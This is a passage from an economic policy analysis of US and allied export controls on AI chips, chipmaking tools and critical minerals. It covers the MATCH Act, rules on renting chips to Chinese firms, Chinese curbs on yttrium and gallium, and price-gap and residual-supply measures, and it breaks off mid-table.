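Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can also claim authority over an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of American software or technology, or was made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. It used this rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC made Huawei's chips in Taiwan with American tools, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders. The same rule lets the United States restrict HBM that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea.

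A related rule covers foreign goods if American parts make up more than a minimum share of their value. That minimum is often 25 percent, but BIS can lower it to zero for sensitive items.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the foreign direct product approach to more chipmaking equipment. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. So the United States claims the power to restrict these countries' tools, but has mostly left that to their governments.

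These powers work because American technology is in almost every advanced chip factory. A factory owner could escape them by removing that technology, but would have to do without the leading design software and many of the best machines for depositing films and etching. This would be very expensive today, but less so if companies had years to prepare and good reason to expect stricter rules.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

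A Chinese company can use a restricted chip without owning it or bringing it into China. It can rent one in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and send its work over the internet. BIS (2026) aimed its November rule at these arrangements.

According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore counts as Chinese.

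"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting chips between them. It also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later turned over to Chinese ones, and it applies regardless of the share of American content. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

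BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it thought buyers there might pass the chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States can still get chips in those countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction.

The rule also affects packaging. Factories and contract packagers must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip if its designer isn't on BIS's approved lists. BIS has now narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, and the remaining ways depend partly on where the designer's parent company is based.

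It's too early to know how well any of this works. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers, and a customer can hide its ownership behind a shell company. Morrison Foerster also call some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so there may be lawsuits.

### When the target can buy elsewhere

If the target of an export control can get the same item from another supplier, the control mostly hurts the exporters who obey it. In American export law, this problem is called foreign availability. Under the regulations, it exists when a country can actually get an item of comparable quality from a source outside the United States, in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective.

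A prototype in a Chinese laboratory doesn't make a scanner available, and neither does a factory that can build three a year when chipmakers need a hundred. A machine that works but ruins half the wafers probably isn't comparable in quality. Even a finding of foreign availability doesn't always end a control, because the government can keep the control on national security grounds while it tries to persuade the other suppliers' governments to restrict their sales too.

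The test counts any source outside the United States, including those in allied countries. A Dutch scanner makes an American control on scanners pointless unless the Netherlands restricts it as well. Whether an item is available abroad therefore depends partly on diplomacy, and a foreign factory can stop counting as an alternative source when its government joins the coalition.

Congress is considering a bill that would define this more precisely for chipmaking tools. According to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), the bill aims to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools that they can't build themselves. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would cover a tool if no "country of concern", a group that includes China and Russia, makes a comparable one in sufficient volume.

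"Sufficient volume" means enough to meet 75 percent of those countries' combined current demand. "Comparable" means that chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as happy to choose the tool for mass production as to choose the market leader's.

This definition of a chokepoint is broad. Suppose Chinese firms made an adequate etching tool and met 70 percent of China's demand. The bill would still cover American and allied etching tools, although the Chinese firms would need to grow by only 43 percent to replace them all. If a coalition supplied 90 percent, they would need to grow tenfold. The bill's quality test is also strict. A Chinese tool might be good enough for SMIC, which has few alternatives, but not for Intel, which has many. It would then fail the test even though it did everything China needed.

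Under the Senate bill, Chinese production would also be judged as of the day the bill becomes law. Officials would review the list every year, but it isn't clear that they could drop a tool because a Chinese company had since caught up.

A second version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), replaces the 75 percent threshold with a looser one, "high volume," which officials would define. But it would expire after five years, while the Senate bill has no end date.

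| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume that takes a tool off the list | 75% of demand from countries of concern | "High volume" |
| Time for allies to match American controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Expiry | None | Five years |

Both versions would restrict repairs and software updates as well as sales. Restricting repairs and updates could matter a great deal, since Chinese factories already have many foreign machines that need regular maintenance. Both versions would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China.

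If an ally doesn't adopt matching controls in time, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's tools. It could restrict the tools directly or restrict the American parts inside them. The House version names some parts that officials should consider, including the light sources for deep ultraviolet scanners.

The MATCH Act isn't law yet. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Its supporters now want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). 葉 expects a final vote before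 the year-end recess (*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026).

### Keeping the Dutch in the coalition

Allied jurisdiction is divided among governments that each have their own companies, voters and relations with China, and the United States has to persuade them one at a time. Clayton and colleagues treat the American coalition, in which they include Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the whole euro area, as if it acted together.

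The Dutch case shows how slow denial through an ally can be. From 2018, American officials pressed the Netherlands to keep EUV scanners out of China, and the Dutch government didn't renew ASML's licence to send one. Restricting the less advanced immersion scanners took longer. The United States restricted its own chipmaking tools in October 2022 and reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023, but the Dutch licence rules for immersion scanners only took effect that September.

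Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up. By early 2024, China accounted for nearly half of ASML's sales of new machines. In October 2023, the United States extended its own law to some capable older models that it thought the Dutch rules left out. The Dutch took over the licensing of those machines a year later. This changed little in practice, except that ASML now applied to The Hague instead of Washington, which evidently mattered to the Dutch government.

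Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", and that the government's priority was to get the MATCH Act removed from the defence bill. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with a strong incentive to play up a quarrel between allies, but other reports support its account. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) describes support for the Dutch position from the European Commission and large EU countries. The EU's trade commissioner has said that allies should settle export controls through discussion, rather than have one ally impose them on the rest.

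According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is also at risk. China now provides about 20 percent of ASML's revenue, and JPMorgan estimates that the restrictions could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, as 葉 reports. The Japanese toolmakers Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face similar pressure.

The steepness of the model makes the problem worse. Suppose a coalition supplies all of a target's imports of some tool, and a member with 10 percent of the supply leaves. The remaining members still have 90 percent, but the target now has a supplier that could replace them all by growing tenfold. So even a small member has the bargaining power to demand a lot in return for its cooperation.

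Losing a large member would be much worse. If South Korea allowed its companies to sell HBM to China and the United States couldn't stop them, the coalition's share would fall from all of the market to about 21.5 percent. If the Netherlands did the same with immersion scanners, the coalition would be left with Nikon, which has 9 percent.

The best argument for the MATCH Act is that a gap in one country's export controls can undo those of all the others, while American toolmakers lose business to Dutch and Japanese rivals. An American threat to withhold parts could also work quickly, because ASML can't redesign a scanner without them in a few months.

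But the United States would be using the same kind of leverage on its allies that it uses on China, and the model predicts that allies who expect threats would also look for alternatives, even at an economic cost. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a powerful country can sometimes keep more of its power by credibly promising to use less of it. European toolmakers won't drop American parts this year, but they may design their next generation of machines with fewer of them. How fast they could do that is one of the main uncertainties about the bill. The Senate text at least acknowledges the danger by calling a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives the most sustainable approach.

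### Ways round a stage

Market shares for a finished product can also mislead because they leave out its suppliers. A scanner maker buys from hundreds of suppliers, some of which have no competitors. ASML makes all finished EUV scanners, but it buys their mirrors from the German company Zeiss and makes key parts of the light source in California. The Dutch, German and American governments could each stop production, but a table of shares in finished scanners would show only Dutch control.

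A target can also bypass a stage entirely. China has never received an EUV scanner, yet SMIC reportedly made its seven-nanometre chips without one, by printing the finest patterns in several passes. This method takes more steps and wastes more chips, so the EUV control did impose a loss, but a much smaller one than an index of 10,000 would suggest. Akimitsu argues that users can't substitute around any layer in the index, so a high score reflects a real bottleneck, but this seems too strong.

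The coalition can try to block this workaround, because the immersion scanners that SMIC needs for it also come from the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act would restrict all of these scanners. But each time the coalition blocks a workaround, it has to control more items, some of which are older and have more suppliers.

The Stimson Center's complaint about the word "chokepoint" is fair here, because officials can easily start applying the word to anything an ally sells to China. The MATCH Act includes a good safeguard against this, a test of volume and quality. However, both versions of the bill also list tools the law would cover "at a minimum". The Senate's list includes every immersion scanner, some etching machines and all chipmaking equipment that already needs a licence for China, and officials would have to restrict most of it whether or not it passed the test.

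## Measuring scarcity and control separately

A company that can't get enough of an input may be facing a worldwide shortage, an export control, or both. Two subtractions help to tell them apart:

World shortfall = world demand − world supply

Target's shortfall = target's demand − (its own output + neutral supply + stocks + diversion)

Demand here means what buyers would buy at the usual price. Neutral supply is what the target can buy from sellers outside the coalition. Stocks are what the target had already stored, and diversion is whatever reaches it despite the control, for example through smugglers or shell companies.

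The first formula includes the coalition's own capacity as part of world supply, but the second leaves it out because the target can't legally buy any of it. If Samsung and SK Hynix doubled their output of HBM, the world shortfall would shrink and might disappear, but a country barred from buying from them could be just as short of HBM as before.

Stocks are a one-off amount, so a target that is 15 units short every year and has 30 in a warehouse can cover the shortfall for two years. The units also have to be comparable. If a domestic chip does half the work of a foreign one, two domestic chips count as one foreign chip.

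### A shortage followed by a glut

In this hypothetical example, world demand for an input is 100 units a year. The target wants 20, and buyers in the coalition's countries want the other 80. The target makes 5 units itself and has no stocks, smuggled imports or neutral supplier.

In year 1 the coalition makes 70 units, so world supply is 75 and the world shortfall is 25. Suppose that without a control everyone gets three-quarters of what they want. The target then gets 15 units, 10 of them from the coalition. With a control it has only the 5 it makes, so it loses 10 units.

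By year 2, the coalition has built more factories and can make 110 units. World capacity is now 115 units, 15 more than total demand. Without a control, the target gets its full 20 units. With a control, it still gets 5, so the control now reduces its supply by 15 units.

| | Year 1, shortage | Year 2, glut |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's capacity | 70 | 110 |
| World shortfall | 25 | −15 (a surplus) |
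| Target's supply without a control | 15 | 20 |
| Target's supply with a control | 5 | 5 |
| Target's shortfall under the control | 15 | 15 |
| **Units the control costs the target** | **10** | **15** |
| Coalition buyers' supply, without and with a control | 60, 70 | 80, 80 |
| Coalition sellers' sales, without and with a control | 70, 70 | 95, 80 |

Under the control, the target is 15 units short in both years. Without it, the target would still have been 5 units short in year 1, so the control causes only 10 units of that year's shortfall. In year 2 the product is plentiful and the control causes all 15, so the coalition has more leverage than it did during the shortage.

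The effects on the coalition also change. In year 1 the 10 units the target would have bought go to the coalition's own buyers, who would otherwise have gone without, and the coalition's factories sell everything they make either way. In year 2 those buyers already have all they want, so nobody takes the units the target would have bought, and the coalition's sellers lose 15 units of sales.

The result for year 1 depends on how sellers divide a short supply among buyers. If the target could outbid everyone else, it would get its full 20 units without a control, and the control would reduce its supply by 15, the same as in year 2. If the coalition's sellers served buyers in their own countries first, those buyers would take all 70 units. The target would then have only its own 5 units with or without the control, so the control would not reduce its supply.

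So during a shortage the target could lose anywhere from zero to 15 units to the same control, while in the glut it loses 15 however the sellers behave. For AI chips, the loss during a shortage is probably closer to the top of that range than the bottom. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of H20s in the tightest months of the packaging shortage, so sellers clearly weren't serving them last.

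### Suppliers outside the coalition

Suppose the target raises its own output from 5 units to 20. Its shortfall is now zero, and the control takes nothing away from it in either year. In year 1 the coalition's buyers would still be 10 units short, but that wouldn't affect the target as long as it kept its output at home.

A neutral supplier is less dependable than a factory at home. Suppose the target again makes only 5 units, but a neutral country offers 15. In the glut of year 2, the coalition makes more than its buyers want, so they don't need the neutral country's units. The target can buy all 15, and the control does not reduce its supply.

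In the shortage of year 1, the coalition's buyers also want the 15 available units. They are 10 units short and the target is 15 short, so orders total 25. If every buyer gets the same fraction of its order, the target gets 9 units and ends up with 14. Without the control, the world supply of 90 would have covered nine-tenths of everyone's demand, and the target would have had 18. The control therefore reduces the target's supply by 4 units in the shortage and by none in the glut.

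Scarcity therefore adds to leverage when the coalition controls only part of the supply, because the coalition's buyers take some of the units that the target would have fallen back on. The Allies did this deliberately with Iberian tungsten. As with tungsten, a target with enough money can undo the effect by paying more. If it outbids the coalition's buyers for all 15 neutral units, it still has its 20 units, but at a higher price.

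China may soon withhold gallium from European buyers. The Greek industrial group Metlen plans to make 50 tonnes a year by 2028, which it believes would cover Europe's current demand. But American and Japanese manufacturers also want gallium from outside China. An American technology company has already contracted for about a quarter of Metlen's planned output, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026).

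That leaves at most about 37 tonnes for Europe. European companies could have had more, but Metlen's chairman complains that they are reluctant to sign long-term contracts.

### Japan's missing yttrium

Yttrium is a metal used in protective coatings inside etching machines and on jet engine turbine blades. China has required licences to export it since April 2025. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, according to 王 (2026), in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*. Japan's imports from all countries fell by about 70 percent, to 294 tonnes.

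These figures allow a rough estimate of Japan's shortfall. Imports fell 70 percent to 294 tonnes, so Japan had imported about 980 tonnes in the same months of the previous year, roughly 90 of them from countries other than China. In 2026 other countries supplied about 276 tonnes, three times as much as before, but replacing China would have required more than ten times the earlier amount. If Japanese companies still wanted 980 tonnes, they were nearly 690 short before they drew on their stocks.

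The true shortfall was smaller, but it's hard to say by how much, because Japan doesn't publish the size of its rare-metal reserves. The memory maker Kioxia and the engine-parts maker IHI said their production hadn't suffered so far. Mitsui Kinzoku, a supplier closer to the raw material, was in worse shape. It turns yttrium into coating material for chipmaking equipment, and said in August that it had none to spare for export to China, where it had just opened a sales office.

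The 276 tonnes are also less reassuring than they look. *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (吳, 2026) reports that Japan has bought more from South Korea and the United States and has started to look to Germany, Turkey and Estonia. But the head of the rare earth company Aclara thinks that much of the yttrium now on sale outside China left China before the controls began. If so, a good part of the supply that looks neutral is existing stock from China, and it will run out.

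### An index from electricity markets

Electricity regulators have a similar problem. Households and factories use about the same amount of power whatever the hourly price, and grids can store only a little of it, so even a fairly small generating company can become indispensable for a few hours.

Suppose ten companies can each generate 10 units of power. The HHI is only 1,000, so the market looks competitive. But if demand reaches 95 units on a hot afternoon and any one company shuts down, the other nine can generate only 90 units, and some customers lose power.

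The residual supply index measures this:

Residual supply index = (total supply − one supplier's capacity) / demand

A value below 1 means demand can't be met without that supplier. On the hot afternoon, the index is 90/95, or 0.95, for each of the ten companies. On a mild night, when demand is 60, the index is 1.5, and any one of them could shut down without causing a shortage.

*Pivotal Oligopoly in Electricity Markets* (Perkehodstev, Lave and Blumsack, 2002) reports that market monitors in California and at PJM, the grid operator for part of the eastern United States, were already using the index in 2002. Colombia's regulator adopted a new way of calculating it in 2023. *Study of offer dynamics in the Colombian electricity market* (2026) compares the new method with the older one.

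The index suits a coalition of governments quite well. Newbery (2008), in *Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets*, found it most useful where there is a single dominant supplier, and a coalition that acts together resembles one. There is also a precedent for treating several suppliers as a group. CAISO (2020), the operator of California's grid, tests what happens when the two or three largest suppliers drop out at once.

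If the three HBM makers together just meet world demand, the same index for HBM is about 0.43 without the largest maker, 0.215 without the two South Korean makers, and zero without all three.

In the imaginary example, the index for the coalition is (75 − 70)/100 = 0.05 in year 1 and (115 − 110)/100 = 0.05 in year 2. The coalition's capacity is included in total supply and then subtracted, so building more factories in the coalition doesn't change the index. The index rises only if others build factories or world demand falls.

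The index has a weakness for this purpose because it describes the whole world rather than one target. It rises to 0.20 whether the target raises its own output to 20 units or a neutral supplier offers 15. In both cases, the target may not depend heavily on the coalition even though the world still does.

Dividing the supply outside the coalition by the target's demand instead gives a more useful ratio, which starts at 5/20, or 0.25, and reaches 1 in both variants. The 75 percent threshold in the Senate version of the MATCH Act is a ratio of this kind.

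Economists disagree about whether the residual supply index can predict what power companies charge. In *Modeling EU Electricity Market Competition Using the Residual Supply Index*, Swinand, Scully and colleagues (2010) found that the index helped explain the gap between prices and costs in Europe, even after controlling separately for scarcity. In *What Does the Evidence Really Say about the Residual Supply Index?*, Arnedillo (2011) replied that this result may have come from errors in the analysis and that the index is irrelevant to the gap.

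The dispute matters less for export controls. A power company holds back supply only if a higher price on its remaining sales makes up for the sales it loses, so regulators need to know how it will set prices. A government that bans a sale has already decided to hold back supply, so the index only has to measure the remaining supply.

### Prices inside and outside China

Outsiders often don't know capacity, stocks or demand well enough to use these formulas. Prices are easier to find, and they can show whether a shortage or a control is affecting the market.

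When traders can move a good freely, they buy it where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, until the price gap is about the cost of shipping. A shortage therefore raises the price everywhere. The world price of copper, for example, averaged about $6,175 a tonne in 2020 and about $13,070 in the first half of 2026, according to Akimitsu. An export control stops this trade at the border, so the price can rise sharply on one side while it stays flat or falls on the other.

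Yttrium is the most extreme case. According to 王, Bloomberg reported on 10 November 2026 that a tonne of the oxide cost about $1.15 million in Europe. That was about 125 times the price in China, where material of the same purity cost $9,144. A week later, the North American price was about $1,650 a kilogram, roughly 185 times the Chinese price, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Goel's *Rare earths prices reach an inflection point as the market heats up* reports that the consultancy CRU forecast Rotterdam prices at 78 times the Chinese price in 2026, well below both of these ratios.

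Worldwide scarcity can explain only a little of this. 吳 reports that by September yttrium cost $1,087 a kilogram in Europe, 174 times its price at the end of 2024, which implies an earlier price of about $6. If the Chinese price was about the same then, it has since risen by roughly half, to $9, while the European price has risen more than 180 times. A cause common to both markets could account for the first 50 percent, but the remaining factor of about 125 arose at the Chinese border.

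The price gap slightly overstates the control's effect on foreign buyers, because the control also lowers the Chinese price by keeping yttrium in China that would otherwise be exported. Without the control, Chinese buyers would pay somewhat more than $9 and Europeans far less than $1,150. The test is good for detecting that a control is keeping buyers and sellers apart, but less good for estimating what the price would be without the control.

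Gallium and the other controlled metals show smaller gaps. The International Energy Agency compared European and Chinese prices in the first half of 2026, and the Bloomberg report gives figures for November.

| | Price outside China as a multiple of the Chinese price, first half of 2026 | The same, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium oxide | – | 125 |
| Dysprosium | About 5 | 20 |
| Gallium | About 5 | 12 |
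| Terbium | About 5 | 8 |
| Germanium | Almost 3 | – |

The two sets of figures come from different sources, so differences in method may account for some of the increase. But the gap grows from 5 times to 20 times, which is too much for method alone to explain.

Prices inside China have also fallen, whereas a worldwide shortage would be expected to raise them. Dysprosium oxide fell from 1,375 yuan a kilogram at the end of April 2026 to 1,230 at the end of May, according to SMM's *Off-Season Dragged Down Rare Earth Prices in May* (2026). Demand was weak and Chinese factories were making more of the oxide. Meanwhile, foreign buyers were getting very little. Goel notes that China's exports of dysprosium and terbium in January were 83 percent lower than a year earlier.

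The evidence for gallium is similar. In Rotterdam it cost $470 to $550 a kilogram on 6 December 2024, according to Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*. Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* reports that by April 2026 the price outside China had reached a record $1,850, while prices inside China held steady. China's exports of raw gallium fell by 94 percent in 2025. Its producers hadn't cut output to match, since they produced 3.4 percent more in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Mar 2026*.

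China already required licences for gallium by 2024, so that year's price is not a pre-control baseline. The price may have been lower before any control, in which case a comparison with 2024 would understate the full effect.

Gallium costs much more in Europe than in China, even though China's ban of December 2024 named only the United States. Chinese exporters need a licence to ship gallium to any country, and gallium that reaches Europe can easily be sent on to the United States. Traders told Argus, a price-reporting agency, that China had probably become stricter about approving exports after smugglers reportedly got restricted goods to the United States. European buyers then had trouble finding supplies too.

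The test works poorly when a government withholds a good from everybody. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and has limited its exports, which is the main reason the price rose by around 130 percent between January 2025 and April 2026, according to the IEA. Most cobalt refineries are in China, so Chinese buyers needed the Congolese supply as much as anyone. A legal restriction caused the rise, but it would be hard to distinguish from a mine collapse by comparing prices in Europe and China. The Arab production cut of 1973 had the same effect on oil prices.

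### Why AI chips are harder to test

For AI chips, China is instead the target of export controls, so a control should raise the price there. If an Nvidia processor cost about the same in Shanghai and San Francisco and both prices were rising, the likely cause would be a shortage, whereas a rise only in Shanghai would more likely be due to the control.

US policy on Nvidia's H200 chip shows how scarcity and control can combine. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of the chip to China with a 25 percent surcharge. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) estimated China's potential demand at $40 billion to $50 billion and noted that, because supply was short, Chinese orders would compete directly with existing customers' orders. Nvidia might then be able to raise prices enough to cover the surcharge or more.

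This is the reverse of year 1 in the imaginary example, where the coalition's buyers gain 10 units when the control begins and would lose them if it ended during the shortage. The licence terms of January 2026 protect American customers' place in the queue, but they wouldn't stop Nvidia from charging those customers more.

The surcharge can also create a price gap by itself. If Nvidia passed all of it on, a Chinese buyer would pay 25 percent more than an American one, even if every Chinese company could buy as many chips as it wanted. A tariff has the same effect. To measure how much of a gap comes from denial, we would first have to subtract these taxes.

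Smuggling also limits the price gap. If smugglers could bring any number of chips into China for 30 percent above the American price, no Chinese buyer would pay more than that, however badly it needed them. A small gap could therefore mean either that chips are getting past the control or that Chinese companies don't much want them. Telling these apart would require an estimate of how many chips are smuggled in.

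The comparison also has to be between equivalent products. TechInsights puts the H200 at 13 times the computing power of the H20, but its H200 figure includes the gain from a technique that skips some of the arithmetic, and its H20 figure doesn't. On the same basis, the H200 has closer to seven times the computing power. The two chips are much closer in memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users. The same H20 price could therefore look like a bargain or a very bad deal, depending on the measure.

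### Other reasons for a gap

Prices can differ between two places even without a ban, particularly when trading is thin. In November, yttrium prices in North America and Europe differed by more than 40 percent, perhaps because purity differed or because a few small sales set each price. According to Argus, some sellers of gallium and germanium in Europe were offering only two to five kilograms at a time to preserve their stock. In such thin markets, a 40 percent gap is weak evidence of a control, while a 125-fold gap is very strong evidence.

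Even small differences in the product can make prices hard to compare. SMM's *Ex-China High-Purity Gallium Prices Continued to Rise Sharply* (2026) reports that high-purity gallium sold for about $2,350 a kilogram in Europe in late May 2026. The April record of $1,850 may well be for an ordinary grade, which is always cheaper, so the two figures are not enough to conclude that the price rose by a quarter in a month.

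Subsidies can create a price gap that looks like the result of an export control. The US Department of Defense guarantees MP Materials, which runs a rare earth mine in California, at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium, two metals used in magnets. The guarantee was worth $8.1 million to the company in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of May, the Chinese price for the oxide of these metals was about $100 a kilogram. China's licensing rules of April 2025 don't cover either metal, so the gap between what MP and a Chinese producer receive isn't a sign that China is withholding them.

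Diversion narrows the gap. In July 2025 an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were shipping gallium under false labels and through third countries, according to Hart and Funaiole, whose customs data suggest that little gets out this way. The United States imported far more gallium in 2025 than in 2024, mostly from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, but these countries recover it from chipmakers' scrap, which contains gallium originally from China. This source therefore can't grow much unless Chinese exports do.

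Stockpiling, in contrast, widens the gap while it lasts. A manufacturer that normally buys a tonne a year may try to buy two when it fears a ban, which raises the price outside China even though no one is using more of the metal. Hart and Funaiole think this may explain part of the rise in gallium prices. They also warn that the US government's new $12 billion mineral reserve, Project Vault, could make the shortage worse if it buys heavily now.

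Stocks that buyers built up earlier have the opposite effect and can hide a control's impact on prices for months. On 6 December 2024, three days after China announced its ban on gallium sales to the United States, the Rotterdam price of gallium was the same as on 8 November. One European trader thought the ban had only made official what China was already doing. Sixteen months later, the price had more than tripled.

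Several traders told S&P Global that older Chinese material still made up most of the rare earth oxides on sale outside China in the summer of 2026. One had expected this material to run short in November, but it ran short in July.

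## What changes for a control when a shortage ends

In the worked example above, the target was 15 units short under the control in both years, whether the world had too little of the input or too much. But a government also has to keep the control in force for years, while some of its own companies lose money by it, and stop the goods from leaking out. The end of a shortage affects how hard both tasks are, because it changes what sellers, domestic buyers, smugglers and rival producers stand to gain. Some of these changes help the control and others weaken it.

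### What a barred sale costs the seller

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, and the government bars a sale to China. In a shortage, another waiting customer buys the chip at the same price, so the maker loses nothing. In a glut, there is no other buyer. The maker loses $20,000 of profit if it hasn't built the chip yet, and could lose as much as $30,000 if it has. Sellers therefore have more reason to lobby against a control when supply is ample.

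Nvidia's recent accounts show how little a lost market can cost while other customers are waiting. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, the company sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation, about 2 percent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. It then stopped selling them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter while assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), though that quarter is a week longer than usual.

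The November rule on rented chips could cost Nvidia much more. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies estimates the loss at $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year. That is 10 to 14 percent of Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue, based on its latest quarter. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, said the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect overall revenue. If that backlog disappeared, the rule would become very expensive for Nvidia.

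A shortage doesn't fully protect a seller from export controls, because some products suit only one market. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts that it couldn't use elsewhere. American companies were short of AI chips at the time, but they wanted faster ones than the H20. Nvidia could put its future packaging capacity to other uses because of that demand, but the demand did little to help it sell the H20s it already had in stock.

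Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months in 2025 pressing for permission to sell the H200 to China, even though Nvidia could have sold nearly everything it made to other customers. He was arguing mainly about the future, and in December 2026 he was still saying that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). A company that expects to lose a market for good will fight a control even if it loses no sales this year. Much of the pressure on a control exists before a shortage ends, and the end of the shortage adds to it.

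Makers of chipmaking tools probably feel the change more. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's sales of new machines in early 2024, partly because memory makers elsewhere had cut their orders during a slump. A complete ban then would have left ASML with few other customers to make up the loss. Today ASML depends less on China, and chipmakers elsewhere want more equipment than the toolmakers can supply, so ASML could probably resell some of the machines that a ban kept out of China. Passing the MATCH Act in 2026 would therefore cost sellers less than passing it during the next slump.

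### American buyers at the front of the queue

During a shortage, a control benefits domestic buyers because they get the chips that the target would have bought. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and Amazon, which both buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported a bill to put American customers ahead of Chinese ones. Once everyone can get enough chips, companies like these gain much less from keeping Chinese buyers out, and the control loses some of its most powerful supporters.

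The bill was the GAIN AI Act, led by Senator Jim Banks. Under the text that the Senate Banking Committee published, a company applying to sell advanced chips to a country of concern would have to certify that it had given Americans a right of first refusal, by announcing the planned sale publicly and letting them buy the chips first. The company would also have to show that it wasn't offering foreigners better prices, but it could export whatever Americans didn't want, as Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* explains.

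Supporters of the GAIN AI Act based their case on the shortage. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*, Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that while chips are scarce, every chip sold abroad is one the United States can't use. Nvidia replied, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes this reply and a White House official's remark in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. It concludes that the bill would solve a problem that doesn't exist.

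The official's forecast was wrong, since wafers and memory both ran short in 2026. Nvidia's claim is harder to check. The company was making H20s for China while packaging lines were full, but outsiders can't see whether this delayed any American orders.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objects that foreign buyers would have less reason to negotiate a deal they could lose at the last minute, which would make American chips worth less abroad. This would matter most in a shortage, when American buyers would often use their right of first refusal. They would rarely use it in a glut, so the chips would go to China.

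Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act. Congress left it out of the annual defence act in December 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Shilov's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. Within weeks, BIS put a milder version of the same idea into the licence terms for the H200.

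### The supply test in the January rule

Under the January terms, an exporter must certify that a sale to China won't delay an American order for any of its advanced chips, including those much newer than the H200. A late delivery of Nvidia's latest processor to a cloud company in Virginia could therefore count against an H200 sale in Shenzhen.

The terms also have gaps. BIS lets exporters take "normal lead times" into account but doesn't define them, and after three years of shortage a long wait may look normal. The clause on foundry capacity doesn't mention packaging or memory, which seem to have been the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. An exporter could in theory take no foundry capacity from American customers and still use up memory that their chips needed. The test for delayed orders ought to catch this, but only if someone can trace the delay to the exporter's sale.

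BIS expresses the volume limit, half of American shipments, as a number of chips in the rule's introduction and as total processing performance in the regulation. The two measures give the same result for a single model, since every H200 has the same rated performance. They could differ if officials also counted weaker chips that the company had sold to China, which the wording may allow.

The regulation limits a chip's shipments to China to half the number shipped to American customers between the day it first went on sale and the day of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by then, it could send up to 500,000 to China. American customers are moving to newer chips, so the limit for an old model soon stops growing, whatever happens to supply.

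| Condition for a licence | During a shortage | Once chips are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| No delay to American orders | Hard to meet | Easy to meet |
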